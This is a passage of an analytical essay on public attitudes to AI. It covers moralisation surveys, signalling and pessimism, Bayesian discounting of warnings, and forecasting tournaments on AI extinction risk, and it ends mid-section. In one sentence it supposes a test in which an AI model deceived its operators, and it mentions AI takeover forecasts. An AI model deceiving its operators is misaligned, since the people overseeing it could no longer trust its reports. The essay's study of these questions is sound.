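Moralisation turns a preference or practical judgement into a matter of right and wrong. The psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, including Inbar from the GM research, looked for moralisation in attitudes to AI and reported the results in a working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*.

The paper's first study measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used about as much of it as headlines about GM food and vaccines, whose opponents psychologists have studied for much longer. One version of the paper adds that moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Journalists often write about AI in moral terms, but that doesn't mean anyone would ignore contrary evidence. For example, a headline about a company cheating its artists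 uses moral language to report a harm.

The next three studies (2a, 2b and 3) surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% of participants opposed it. Most opponents were consequence insensitive. Most also said that the use would be wrong everywhere and that the amount of it made no difference.

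"Most" here means most opponents, so the share of the public is smaller. If 6% of people oppose a use, between 3% and 6% of the public oppose it unconditionally, and if 44% oppose it, between 22% and 44% do. Even the most unpopular use of AI in these surveys therefore has a smaller share of unconditional opponents than GM food, which 46% of the whole American sample opposed unconditionally.

The researchers also tested whether people moralise each use of AI separately. They used structural equation modelling, which tests how few underlying scores can reproduce a pattern of answers. A single score fitted the answers best. Someone who moralised AI art, for example, also tended to moralise AI lawyers. The researchers interpret this as a general moral feeling about AI rather than a separate weighing of risks and benefits for each use. They also found that people who moralised AI typically defended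 their opposition in practical terms.

The researchers reasonably argue that if people's objections were practical, they should vary from one use to another. Invented facts are a serious fault in a legal adviser but hardly matter in a picture of a dragon. But a single score can also summarize someone's answers about different uses because one belief applies to all of them. A person who thinks all these products rest on stolen work has a reason to oppose every one of them, and so does a person who distrusts the companies that make them. The analysis shows that the answers are correlated, but not why.

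In the last study, participants from two of the surveys returned 75 and 573 days later for an essay-grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Those who had moralised AI more in the survey used it less. One standard deviation more moralisation, roughly the gap between an average scorer and someone who outscores five people in six, was associated with a 42% decrease in AI use. If average scorers used AI for 50 essays out of 100, people one standard deviation above them would use it for about 29.

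This is the most persuasive of the findings because people gave up something of value to them and the survey predicted it long in advance. It is good evidence that they meant what they had said, but weaker evidence that they had not thought about it, since someone who had carefully concluded that a machine should not judge a person's work would also decline to use one.

The paper's claims have changed between versions. An early two-study version reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses: art, companionship and legal work. It cited the single score as support for the idea that moral attitudes come first and rationalisations later. A later version, also with two studies, added that most participants do not oppose using AI at all. The four-study version concludes that resistance to AI is "partly moral in nature", which is easier to defend than the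 claim that moral attitudes come first.

Inzlicht has put the case more strongly in public. According to the notice for his talk in Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), practical worry cannot explain the pattern, and moralisation "makes a person ignore evidence". The studies don't support a claim that strong. Saying that imaginary benefits would not change your mind is different from ignoring real ones, and a correlation between moralisation and AI use does not show that moralisation caused the refusals.

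### Judging uses of AI one at a time

The range from 6% to 44% suggests that people distinguish between uses of AI. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) studied those distinctions in a survey of 589 Americans, with hypotheses published in advance. The survey covered 100 ways of using or treating AI, and each participant considered 12. For each one, participants ticked whether it was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural and whether it reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Average ratings ran from 1.31 for letting an AI decide on launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

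The researchers used the ticks to predict each use's average rating, with a formula fitted to the other 99 uses. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation between uses, while risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%. So participants responded to consequences, but they also marked a use down for being dishonest or unnatural, and a company cannot answer those objections with figures on how much time its product saves.

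With this method, people who dislike a use may tick everything bad about it. To guard against that, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the ticks of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it. The predictions then accounted for 46.6% of the variation, which is much less than before but still substantial.

People who accepted a use of AI and people who rejected it broadly agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed about which were beneficial (0.20). This may explain some of the unconditional answers in the moralisation surveys, because an opponent who sees no benefit in AI companions may have little interest in how great the benefit would have to be to justify them.

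These results are compatible with the finding of a single moral attitude to AI, because that finding concerns differences between people, while these results concern differences among each person's ratings. Suppose Ana rates an AI tutor 6, an AI companion 4 and an AI weapon 2, while Ben rates them 5, 3 and 1. Ben rates each one a point lower than Ana does because his general attitude to AI is cooler. He also judges case by case, as Ana does, and the qualities of the three systems explain why both rate the tutor highest and the weapon lowest.

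In *Why (not) use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) came closer to the test by asking people on both sides what would change their minds. Each of the 197 participants considered five systems that either did a job, such as teaching or law, or gave health advice. They said whether each system should exist and why, then completed a sentence about when they would take the opposite view. A language model sorted the 985 answers, and the researchers checked its work against 100 answers that people had sorted.

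In 53% of answers, the condition concerned how well the system worked. In 40% it concerned how people would use it, and in 36% its effect on society. Some answers named more than one condition. Only 7% fell into the "not applicable" group, which included people who said they would not change their minds.

That 7% covers supporters and opponents together, so it can't be compared directly with the moralisation surveys. Judging by the average ratings, opponents gave roughly 29% of the answers. Even if every "not applicable" answer came from an opponent, only about a quarter of opponents' answers would have been unconditional, whereas Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that most opponents were unconditional in their opposition.

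The two studies covered different uses of AI, but the form of the question probably explains much of the gap between their results. A box marked "no matter how great the benefits" lets people declare how strongly they feel. When people are asked to complete a sentence that ends in "if", some will make up a condition to fill the space. The true share of unconditional opponents is probably between the two results.

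Mun and colleagues found an association between appealing to rules and rejecting a use of AI. One participant wrote that "Having artificial intelligence try and sell you things is immoral". About 62% of participants opposed an AI primary school teacher, and 30% of the answers about it appealed to a rule or value instead of an outcome. About 17% opposed an AI doing technical support, and 8% of the answers about it appealed to a rule or value. Even for the teacher, most answers were about costs and benefits.

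### Whether an unconditional objection can be reasoned

A reasoned position need not be based on consequences. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives an example when it discusses AI systems that in effect hire employees, approve loans and sentence criminals. Conscience makes people take time over decisions with moral weight. Handing such a decision to a machine that feels nothing "seems like cheating", and it lets the people who run the machine escape guilt and regret.

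Someone who holds this view will not give it up on learning that software predicts reoffending better than judges do, so they are consequence insensitive. But they would have to reconsider if the software turned out to have experiences, or if a judge remained fully answerable for every sentence the software suggested. Their opinion does depend on reasons, though not on the ones covered in the survey.

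The rule "do not replace human art" could work in the same way. An illustrator might believe that a picture is a way for one person to tell another something, and that a picture made without that intent communicates nothing. A listener can test this by asking whether her rule allows photographs, or the work of an artist who spends a month directing an image generator through two hundred drafts. If she can say where the rule applies, and accepts the answer even when it goes against her tastes, she has thought about it. If the rule forbids everything that involves AI and nothing else, dislike of AI better explains her position.

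People can also have practical reasons for supporting a rule without exceptions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion on military AI in nine countries, measured agreement with statements such as one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. A respondent might agree because she expects commanders to abuse any exception, which is a forecast. The researchers wanted to measure opposition on principle, and they note that their questions are less suited to finding opposition that depends on results. To find that, a survey would have to vary how well the weapons perform or how many civilians they harm.

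According to Inzlicht's introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she agrees that an unconditional moral objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is. That seems the right question, but the surveys can't settle it because they measure how firmly people hold a rule, not how good their reasons are.

Another objection is that the survey asks people to imagine something they don't believe. *No Absolutism Here* (Gray and Schein, 2016) makes this criticism of the GM study, noting that the people who would ban GM food regardless of its benefits also thought it was harmful and had few benefits. Similarly, nearly everyone would say yes if asked whether to prohibit child prostitution however great its benefits. By the survey's standard they are insensitive to harm, even though they object because it harms children.

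They also reanalysed the GM data. Absolutists who saw more risk in GM food wanted stricter regulation, and this link was somewhat stronger among them than among other opponents (coefficients of 0.56 and 0.41). If absolutists did not care about consequences, their beliefs about risk should not have affected how much regulation they wanted.

That is a strong point, but the causation may run the other way. Scott and colleagues had already noted that beliefs about risk can follow from an attitude, so that a person who loathes GM food comes to believe it causes disease. A person who refuses to trade off a value may also think that violating it does harm. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to change people's beliefs about the harm and see whether their opposition changed too. Even an unconditional objection may change. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*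 (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019) reports that moral opposition responds to moral counter-arguments.

All these surveys measure whether people think it is wrong to use AI, which is a separate question from whether AI will turn out badly. Someone can expect AI to cure diseases and still think it wrong to sell lonely people an artificial girlfriend, and a risk pessimist can use a chatbot every day. The moralisation research is therefore little evidence of whether people who forecast disaster would revise their forecasts, and it would be a mistake to cite it against them.

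### Putting the question to enthusiasts

Researchers seldom ask enthusiasts whether they would support a technology regardless of its effects, but *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) did so in a survey of 636 Germans about GM food. It gave opponents and supporters mirror-image statements, asking supporters whether the law should allow GM food "regardless of how great the risks and how small the benefits". Opponents were significantly more absolutist than supporters.

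This counts in the supporters' favour, but their statement was also easier to reject, because there is hardly anything people would permit whatever the risks, while they would ban many things, such as torture or slavery, whatever the benefits. A closer match for an AI enthusiast would be "It would be wrong to slow AI development, however great the danger." An enthusiast who sees technological progress as a moral duty might well agree with that.

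Psychologists who study moralisation also have opinions about AI. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Inzlicht calls AI "normal technology" and complains that "otherwise smart people lose their minds" when someone praises it. Risk pessimists dispute that AI is normal technology, so it is fair to ask him what would change his mind. His opinion has no bearing on whether his data are sound.

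### An interview for either side

The questions below work for both opponents and enthusiasts of AI. They work best when the interviewer sticks to one use of AI or one forecast.

1. What exactly do you want people to do about this, or what do you expect to happen?
2. What are all your reasons, and would any of them be enough without the others?
3. What could you learn in the next two years that would change your mind?
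4. Suppose your most important reason turned out to be false. What would you think then?
5. Do you believe that it could turn out to be false?
6. If no result would change your mind, what makes your rule right, and where does it stop applying?

Suppose a parent opposes AI tutors in her daughter's school and the head teacher wants to buy them. The parent says children will learn less with the tutors, but that she would accept them if a year-long trial found that children learned more. The head teacher says children will learn more, but that he would cancel the order if the trial found that they didn't. Judging by what they say, both hold reasoned positions, and the same trial could settle the argument.

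The parent might instead say that no trial would change her mind, because children should learn from someone who cares about them. The interviewer can then ask about textbooks and recorded lessons, which can't care about a child. If she accepts those because a teacher chooses them, she has a principle, and it should make her willing to consider an AI tutor that a teacher supervises. The head teacher might say that schools must never hold back a new technology. He should then explain why that applies to AI tutors and not to every other technology he has been offered.

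People often answer the fourth question with "That will never happen," a forecast that interviewers easily mistake for stubbornness. The fifth question gives people a chance to say that they are making a forecast, and the conversation can then turn to the evidence for it. Someone who replies "I don't care whether it happens" is instead suggesting that the outcome wouldn't change their opinion.

The conditions people name for changing their minds can also be too hard or too easy to meet. An opponent who would accept AI only if it never made a mistake has conceded nothing, and neither has an enthusiast who would reconsider only after a million deaths. At the other extreme, one participant in Mun and colleagues' study supported an AI lifestyle coach but would change their mind if "it caused harm to even one person". Any product with enough users will do that, so this participant either held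 the opinion very lightly or had not thought about the condition.

The interviewer can ask for numbers when the opinion is a forecast. Suppose a risk pessimist puts the chance of disaster at 30%. A laboratory is about to test a new method of controlling AI, and she thinks it has an even chance of working. If success would lower her estimate to 20%, failure must raise it to 40%, because the two must average to her current 30%. She is making a mistake if she would treat success as a sign that the system is hiding something and failure as a sign that it is out of control, because both results would then raise her estimate. An enthusiast makes the same mistake if he treats every success as proof that AI works and every failure as proof that it will soon improve.

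All of these answers are predictions about oneself, and Gray and Schein point out that people are bad at predicting how they would respond to hypothetical situations. It therefore helps to write the answers down and return to them when one of the conditions comes true. The parent and the head teacher should also agree on how to measure learning before the trial starts, because whoever dislikes the result can easily object to the test afterwards.

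## Testing whether pessimism is said for its effect on an audience

People who explain what would change their mind about AI may care what their listener thinks of them. If a speaker is pessimistic about AI mainly to impress people, the pessimism should vary with the audience and be stronger in public than in private. It should weaken when the speaker can earn money by being accurate. It should also do the speaker little harm, because a pose isn't worth keeping up if it harms the speaker more than it helps.

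Suppose a novelist tells an audience at a literary festival that AI will soon drive human authors out of business. If she is saying this for effect, she will probably say something milder to her brother, who works in software. She will hesitate to bet £500 that publishers will release fewer novels by human authors in five years' time, and she won't turn down a well-paid contract because of her prediction. If she tells her brother the same thing, takes the bet and refuses the contract, there seems to be little reason to think she was speaking for effect.

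These signs can mislead. A doctor who describes the same illness differently to a patient and to a colleague isn't posing if the prognosis stays the same. So a listener should compare the novelist's forecasts to different audiences, not her tone. Private opinions can also be gloomier than public ones. An employee of an AI company may praise its safety work on stage but worry about it at home, in which case it is the optimism that is expressed for its effect on an audience.

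Someone who has long expected disaster will attract people who agree, and will then appear to be telling them what they want to hear. Checking what the speaker said before they had an audience helps show whether the view came first, as Alexander did when he traced Dario Amodei's worries back to 2013.

Caswell had the impression that many journalists in Perugia were more critical of AI in public than in private. This is consistent with pessimism being expressed for its effect on an audience, but controlled experiments would be better evidence.

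### Whether negativity earns credit

People would gain by sounding gloomy only if audiences thought better of gloomy people. The best-known evidence that audiences do is an experiment the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1983 as "Brilliant but Cruel". According to the journalist Clive Thompson's account in The Dish (2014), Amabile took excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews by the same reviewer, removed the reviewer's name, and edited each excerpt into a positive and a negative version. She then asked 55 students how intelligent the reviewer was. They thought the negative reviewer was smarter, "by a lot", as Amabile told Thompson, but also less warm and more cruel.

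Amabile also reports in her abstract that negative reviewers seemed more intelligent even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful. Most of the abstract appears in Three-Toed Sloth's *New Year's Eve Self-Knowledge Blogging* (2007). At the end of the abstract, which appears in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, she acknowledges that earlier research had produced apparently contradictory results. Her sample of 55 students was also small.

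An earlier paper by Amabile and Ann Glazebrook bears more directly on signalling because it deals with the critic's audience. According to Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023), people in that study judged others' work more harshly when they felt insecure about their intellectual standing or expected an audience of higher status than their own. We would expect this of people who criticise partly to look clever.

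Harsh judges are not necessarily more accurate. Progress Focused also describes a study in which Justin Berg asked circus professionals to predict which new acts audiences would like. Managers, who select acts, did no better than laypeople and underrated the most novel acts. Performers who created acts judged their colleagues' work more accurately than the managers did, but overrated their own. Berg attributes the managers' errors to the habits of their job, not to showing off. If his result carries over to technology, engineers who build similar products for other companies would be the best people to ask about an AI product.

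### Cynics and cheerful people

Cynicism is the belief that people always act out of self-interest, even when they seem kind. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) studied whether people expect cynics to be cleverer than others and whether they actually are.

In the first experiment, 195 Americans read about two people. One believed that most people are selfish and would lie or cheat for gain, and the other believed the opposite. Participants chose which of the two would do better at various tasks. On average, they chose the cynic for 70% of the intellectual tasks, such as solving a maths problem, but for only 6% of the social tasks, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. Participants' own cynicism made no detectable difference to their choices.

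The size of the effect depended on the wording. In the first experiment, the researchers described the other person as "idealistic", which may suggest gullibility. When they changed this to "positive" and left out the social tasks, participants chose the cynic only 56% of the time. In another experiment, 152 British adults could choose any mixture of the two outlooks, and thought the ideal person for intellectual work would be 56% cynic. People seem to associate cynicism with intelligence only weakly.

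Stavrova and Ehlebracht found the opposite association in test results from surveys of about 200,000 people in 30 countries. In a sample of 9,197 German adults, those who scored higher on tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics, science and computing tended to be less cynical, though the correlation was modest (−0.25). If you picked two of these people at random, the more cynical one would have the lower score roughly 58% of the time. Among 879 younger Germans, those who had done better on an ability test at 16 to 18 were less cynical one to seven years later.

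In a comparison between countries, able people tended to be cynical where institutions were corrupt and the law was weak, and less so elsewhere. Less able people were cynical wherever they lived. So the abler people's cynicism seems to have responded to evidence, as a reasoned position should.

Cheerfulness can also make a person look bad, but only when it is extreme. Barasch, Levine and Schweitzer (2016), in *Bliss is ignorance*, asked 239 students to imagine a colleague who always answered "How are you?" with "Fine", "Good" or "Great!", and showed them a photograph with a matching expression. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the colleague's naivety at an average of 2.79 for "Fine", 2.59 for "Good" and 3.42 for "Great!" They suspected the very happy colleague of avoiding unpleasant information.

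The same students did not think the very happy colleague was less competent, and they liked that colleague more than the one who was merely fine. In another experiment, with 390 students and five levels of happiness, perceived naivety rose most steeply at the top of the scale. An enthusiast who says AI will be useful probably runs little risk of seeming naive, but the risk may be greater for one who beams while predicting the end of disease.

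Neither optimism nor pessimism is a reliable sign of intelligence. *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* (Dawson, 2023) used data on 36,312 British adults who said each year whether they expected to be better off a year later, and compared their answers with what then happened to their household income. People with the highest cognitive ability were 34.8% less likely than those with the lowest to be too optimistic, 22% more likely to be right, and 53.2% more likely to be too pessimistic. Abler people therefore tended to be gloomier about their own finances, although they tended to be less gloomy about human nature.

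None of these studies is about AI. Participants judged book reviewers, cynics and cheerful colleagues, not people forecasting the effects of a technology. A reviewer who pans a novel is judging something that already exists, and someone pessimistic about AI risk, unlike a cynic, may think well of human nature. The studies make it plausible that some people gain credit by being gloomy about AI, but they can't show how much credit, or how many people say gloomy things to get it.

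### Jason Crawford's explanation

Pessimism may sound clever even when the speaker isn't trying to impress anyone. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, explains why in his essay *Why pessimism sounds smart* (2022). People usually notice a problem before they find the solution, so an optimist about a hard problem has to rely on a breakthrough that nobody can yet describe, which sounds fanciful. Someone who considers only proven methods sounds prudent but tends to be pessimistic, because those methods haven't solved the problem. Forecasts of oil shortages, for example, often counted only proven reserves and left out undiscovered oil.

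Crawford's explanation fits some AI pessimists better than others. A capability sceptic can list mistakes that today's chatbots make, while an enthusiast has to appeal to chatbots that don't exist yet. Risk pessimists lack this advantage when they predict how powerful AI will become, because they too are describing systems nobody has built. They have it again when they discuss safety. Hubinger can say that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, while anyone who expects one has to be vague about what it will be.

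Vague optimism has often turned out to be right, and Crawford is correct that sounding naive isn't evidence of being wrong. But neither point shows that people will solve a particular problem, or solve it in time.

Crawford's account and Amabile's can both be true. His doesn't explain her result, because a book review doesn't depend on future inventions, and she didn't study forecasts. Researchers could test which explanation applies to AI by having actors deliver hopeful and gloomy forecasts that are equally specific. If audiences still thought the gloomy actor was more intelligent, they would be giving credit for gloom itself. If the difference disappeared, Crawford's explanation would be more plausible.

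### Paying people for accurate answers

Political scientists have a more direct way to test for expressive responding, which is when someone gives a survey answer that is more partisan than what they believe. A Republican who suspects that unemployment is falling under a Democratic president might criticize the president by telling an interviewer that it is rising.

Donald Trump said the crowd at his 2017 inauguration was larger than the one at Barack Obama's. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the two crowds and asked which had more people. About 15% of Republicans chose Trump's, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats, a difference that is hard to explain as sincere error.

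Researchers usually can't be so sure what people really believe, so they pay a randomly chosen group for correct answers and see whether the gap between the parties shrinks. Economists did this with inflation forecasts in several waves of surveys around the 2024 presidential election. Some people answered an ordinary survey, while others could earn more for more accurate forecasts. Payment reduced the gap between the parties by roughly 70%, and the paid forecasts were also closer to those of professionals.

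Most results are less dramatic. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises a reanalysis by the political scientist Matthew Graham of 44 studies containing 242 survey questions. Some studies paid respondents for correct answers, and others used methods such as asking them to be honest. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats and Republicans ordinarily differed by about 19 points. These methods reduced the gap to about 14 points, so most of it remained.

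A smaller gap doesn't prove that people had been lying, either. Payment may make them think harder and remember facts that don't suit their party, such as a sister who found a job easily. Graham told PsyPost that "we don't really understand why" surveys exaggerate partisan bias. He tried to separate lying from biased reasoning in an experiment with more than 2,800 American adults in April and May 2025, and concluded that expressive responding did not explain partisan views of the economy after Trump's win. The belief that Trump's opponents stole the 2020 election also appears to be sincere. Researchers found no significant sign of expressive responding in it, and none of their estimates among Republicans was larger than two percentage points.

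Malka and Adelman make a different objection in *Expressive Survey Responding*. They call the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political questions "limited and ambiguous", and argue that people often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for a loyalty that hardly changes. If asserting one claim would lose them money, they drop it and keep the loyalty. When money is at stake, a man may give up the claim that chatbots are useless but still oppose them just as firmly, so the bet shows what he thinks of that claim but very little about why he is opposed.

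No published experiment seems to have compared paid and unpaid answers about AI from enthusiasts and pessimists. The moralisation research comes close, because people who objected to AI gave up a benefit in its essay-grading task, but the task measured whether they used AI rather than what they believed about it.

Researchers could easily run such an experiment by asking 2,000 people how many translators will have jobs in a year, or how often a new chatbot will give wrong answers on a particular medical test. They would pay half of the people up to $20 for accuracy. If enthusiasts and pessimists disagreed less when paid, some of their disagreement in ordinary surveys would come from speaking for effect or reasoning carelessly. The researchers should measure how much each group's answers change, because the enthusiasts' answers might change more.

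Betting is harder to use as a test of predictions about extinction, because someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect the winnings. A sensible person would refuse that bet whatever they believed. Betting works for short-term claims that a third party can check, such as whether a model will pass a dangerous-capabilities test by a certain date. These bets can show whether a risk pessimist is careful about such claims, which is some guide to how careful they are about their other claims.

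### Admitting to using AI

The closest available evidence about audiences and AI concerns people who use AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who imagined using an AI tool at work expected others to think them lazier and less competent than if they had used a different tool, and were less willing to tell their managers and colleagues about it. Participants who read about employees did judge those who got help from AI to be lazier and less competent than those who got other help or none.

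The penalty depended on who was judging. In a simulated hiring task, managers who didn't use AI were less likely to hire a candidate who used it regularly, while managers who often used AI tended to prefer such a candidate. In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI.

These results give people a reason to hide their use of AI or disparage it around some people, and to exaggerate their use to a boss who likes it. But nobody in these experiments gained or lost respect for a forecast about AI. The penalty would fall on a risk pessimist who uses a chatbot all day, but not on an enthusiast who writes without AI.

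### What enthusiasts stand to gain

Enthusiasm about AI has obvious rewards, many of them financial. A founder raising money has to persuade investors that the product will be enormous. An employee with shares gains when other people believe in the company. A middle manager whose chief executive has ordered everyone to adopt AI will probably report that adoption is going well.

A listener can check these people for the same signs of performance by comparing what the manager tells the chief executive with what he tells a friend at another firm, or by asking the founder to accept payment only if the product meets its targets. If a company sells shares to the public, the listener can compare its sales pitch with the list of risks in its prospectus, because investors can sue if the prospectus conceals something important. The list will tend to overstate the risks, since lawyers prefer to include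 too much.

Critics such as Seymour say that talk of danger also works as advertising. If advertising were the whole explanation, companies should give their strongest warnings to investors and customers, and soften them when a government responds by proposing an expensive rule. Advertising would explain very well why a company supports a rule that only its small competitors would struggle to meet, but it is hard to see how it would explain support for a rule that would cost the company more than it would cost its rivals.

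In October 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and were creating fear of human extinction to get laws that would hold it back. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied on X that Ng's account did not fit his own decision to leave Google so that he could speak freely about the threat.

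Both men could be right, since Ng was talking about companies and Hinton about himself. Ng had his own interests, because he teaches AI and invests in start-ups that use it, and strict rules could hurt those start-ups. That doesn't make him wrong about the lobbyists. Ignoring everyone with something to gain would mean ignoring almost everyone who knows much about AI.

People who accuse others of selfish motives have an audience too. Research on cynicism applies more directly to them than to people who expect AI to go badly, because a cynic in that research is someone who sees self-interest behind apparently good actions. Explaining every warning as marketing, or every hopeful forecast as a sales pitch, is cynical in this sense. If audiences think cynics are clever, these accusers may also seem intelligent. A listener can fairly ask whether they would make the same accusation in front of people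 who would dislike hearing it.

### How much to discount a warning

A listener who has decided that an audience rewards warnings can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount one. Suppose that 30 of 100 people who work with AI have seen bad evidence, such as a test in which a model deceived its operators. One of the 100 gives a warning, and the listener wants to know how likely it is that this person has seen such evidence. Before the warning, the probability was 30%.

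Suppose that 90% of those who have seen bad evidence would warn people, and only 10% of the others would. That makes 27 warnings from the 30 people in the first group and 7 from the 70 in the second. Of the 34 people who warn, 27 have seen bad evidence, so a listener who hears a warning should raise their estimate that the speaker has seen bad evidence to 79%.

Now suppose that audiences applaud warnings, and that 60% of the people who have seen nothing would therefore give one too. They add 42 warnings instead of 7. Only 27 of the 69 people who warn have seen bad evidence, and the estimate rises to just 39%. The general formula is

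P(evidence | warning) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *f*),

where *f* is the share of people without bad evidence who would warn anyway. When *f* is 0.9, the warning is worth nothing, because both groups are equally likely to give it, and the estimate stays at 30%. It falls below 30% only if people who have seen nothing are *more* likely to warn than people who have seen something. That could happen, for example if those with real evidence had signed agreements not to talk. But someone who makes this argument needs to show that it is so, and pointing at the applause doesn't show it.

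A penalty has the opposite effect. If speakers could lose their jobs for warning people, perhaps only half of those with worrying evidence would do it, and 2% of the others. The estimated chance that someone who gives a warning has worrying evidence would then rise to about 91%, which is why resignations attract so much attention.

Reassurance works the same way. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a sales director has seen good evidence that a product is safe. Because he earns a commission, the director would call the product safe 85% of the time without such evidence, and 90% of the time with it. When he calls it safe, the listener should raise the 30% estimate only to about 31%. His assurance gives the listener almost no information, though the product may still be safe.

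The weak point in all these calculations is *f*, which nobody has measured for AI. Two listeners who agree about everything else may put *f* at 0.2 and 0.8, and so arrive at 66% and 33%. They can narrow the difference by looking at how the speaker behaves in front of other audiences. They can also ask to see the evidence, and the applause matters much less once they have seen it.

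## Judging pessimistic forecasts by their reasons and their record

A forecast can come true even if the forecaster made it to impress people, so listeners eventually have to check the prediction itself. A checkable prediction needs an outcome, a date and a probability. Jacob Coxon's remark that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" has an outcome and a date but no probability, since "could" covers both a one-in-a-million chance and a nine-in-ten chance. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within ten years is better, because someone who thinks the chance is 1% can tell they disagree.

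Waiting to see who was right doesn't work well for forecasts of catastrophe. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts, and even if it doesn't, the outcome may be weak evidence about which forecaster to trust. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, another puts it at 0.12%, and a listener trusts them equally. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the first forecaster will have given that outcome an 80% chance and the second 99.88%, so the listener's confidence that the second is the better guide should rise only from 50% to 56%.

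That leaves two things to examine: the cruxes behind the forecast, especially those that events will settle long before 2100, and the track record of the forecaster or of people who reason the same way.

### Two months of organised disagreement

The figures of 20% and 0.12% come from the most thorough attempt so far to find the cruxes. It followed a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had four months to discuss their forecasts and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed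 the other's view.

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk, so the institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. In this method, opponents try to state each other's views fairly and work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024.

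They recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended or approved the concerned participants. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

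The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's position.

The median concerned forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptical forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. At least three of the six did so because of news that governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%.

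Small shifts in belief may be normal in adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had tried the method said whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

One sceptic raised their forecast for an unusually good reason. They had told another participant that there was perhaps an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. Anyone who expects to be more worried in future should be more worried now, and the sceptic realised that "maybe that means my forecast is too low" and multiplied it by ten. They later changed it again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic", and ended at 0.0001%.

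### What a crux is worth

The same rule can be used to measure how much a crux matters. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise her forecast to 30%. If it doesn't happen, her forecast must fall to 5%, because 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Her forecast has a 20% chance of rising 20 points and an 80% chance of falling 5, so she should expect it to move 8 points on average.

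A forecaster will often learn less by watching for more dramatic events. If an event would raise her forecast to 50% but has only a 1% chance of happening, finding out whether it happens should move her forecast by just 0.8 points on average. Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flags" for such events, which are unlikely but matter a great deal if they happen.

Percentage points are a poor measure for someone whose forecast is 0.1%, since even a doubling hardly registers. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic measure, the "value of information". If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the crux, then

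VOI = P(*C*) × D(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*)),

where D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

D measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*, and it is zero when they are equal. With logarithms to base 10, the forecaster's first crux has a value of about 0.019. Finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.141, which is the most she could learn. Her crux is therefore worth nearly 14% of the maximum.

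The participants rarely found a question as informative. The median value of each person's most informative question was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. All of these values depend on people correctly predicting their own reactions, but participants who had expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts lowered those forecasts when politicians started paying attention.

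### The questions that mattered

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four others, some of which repeated earlier questions.

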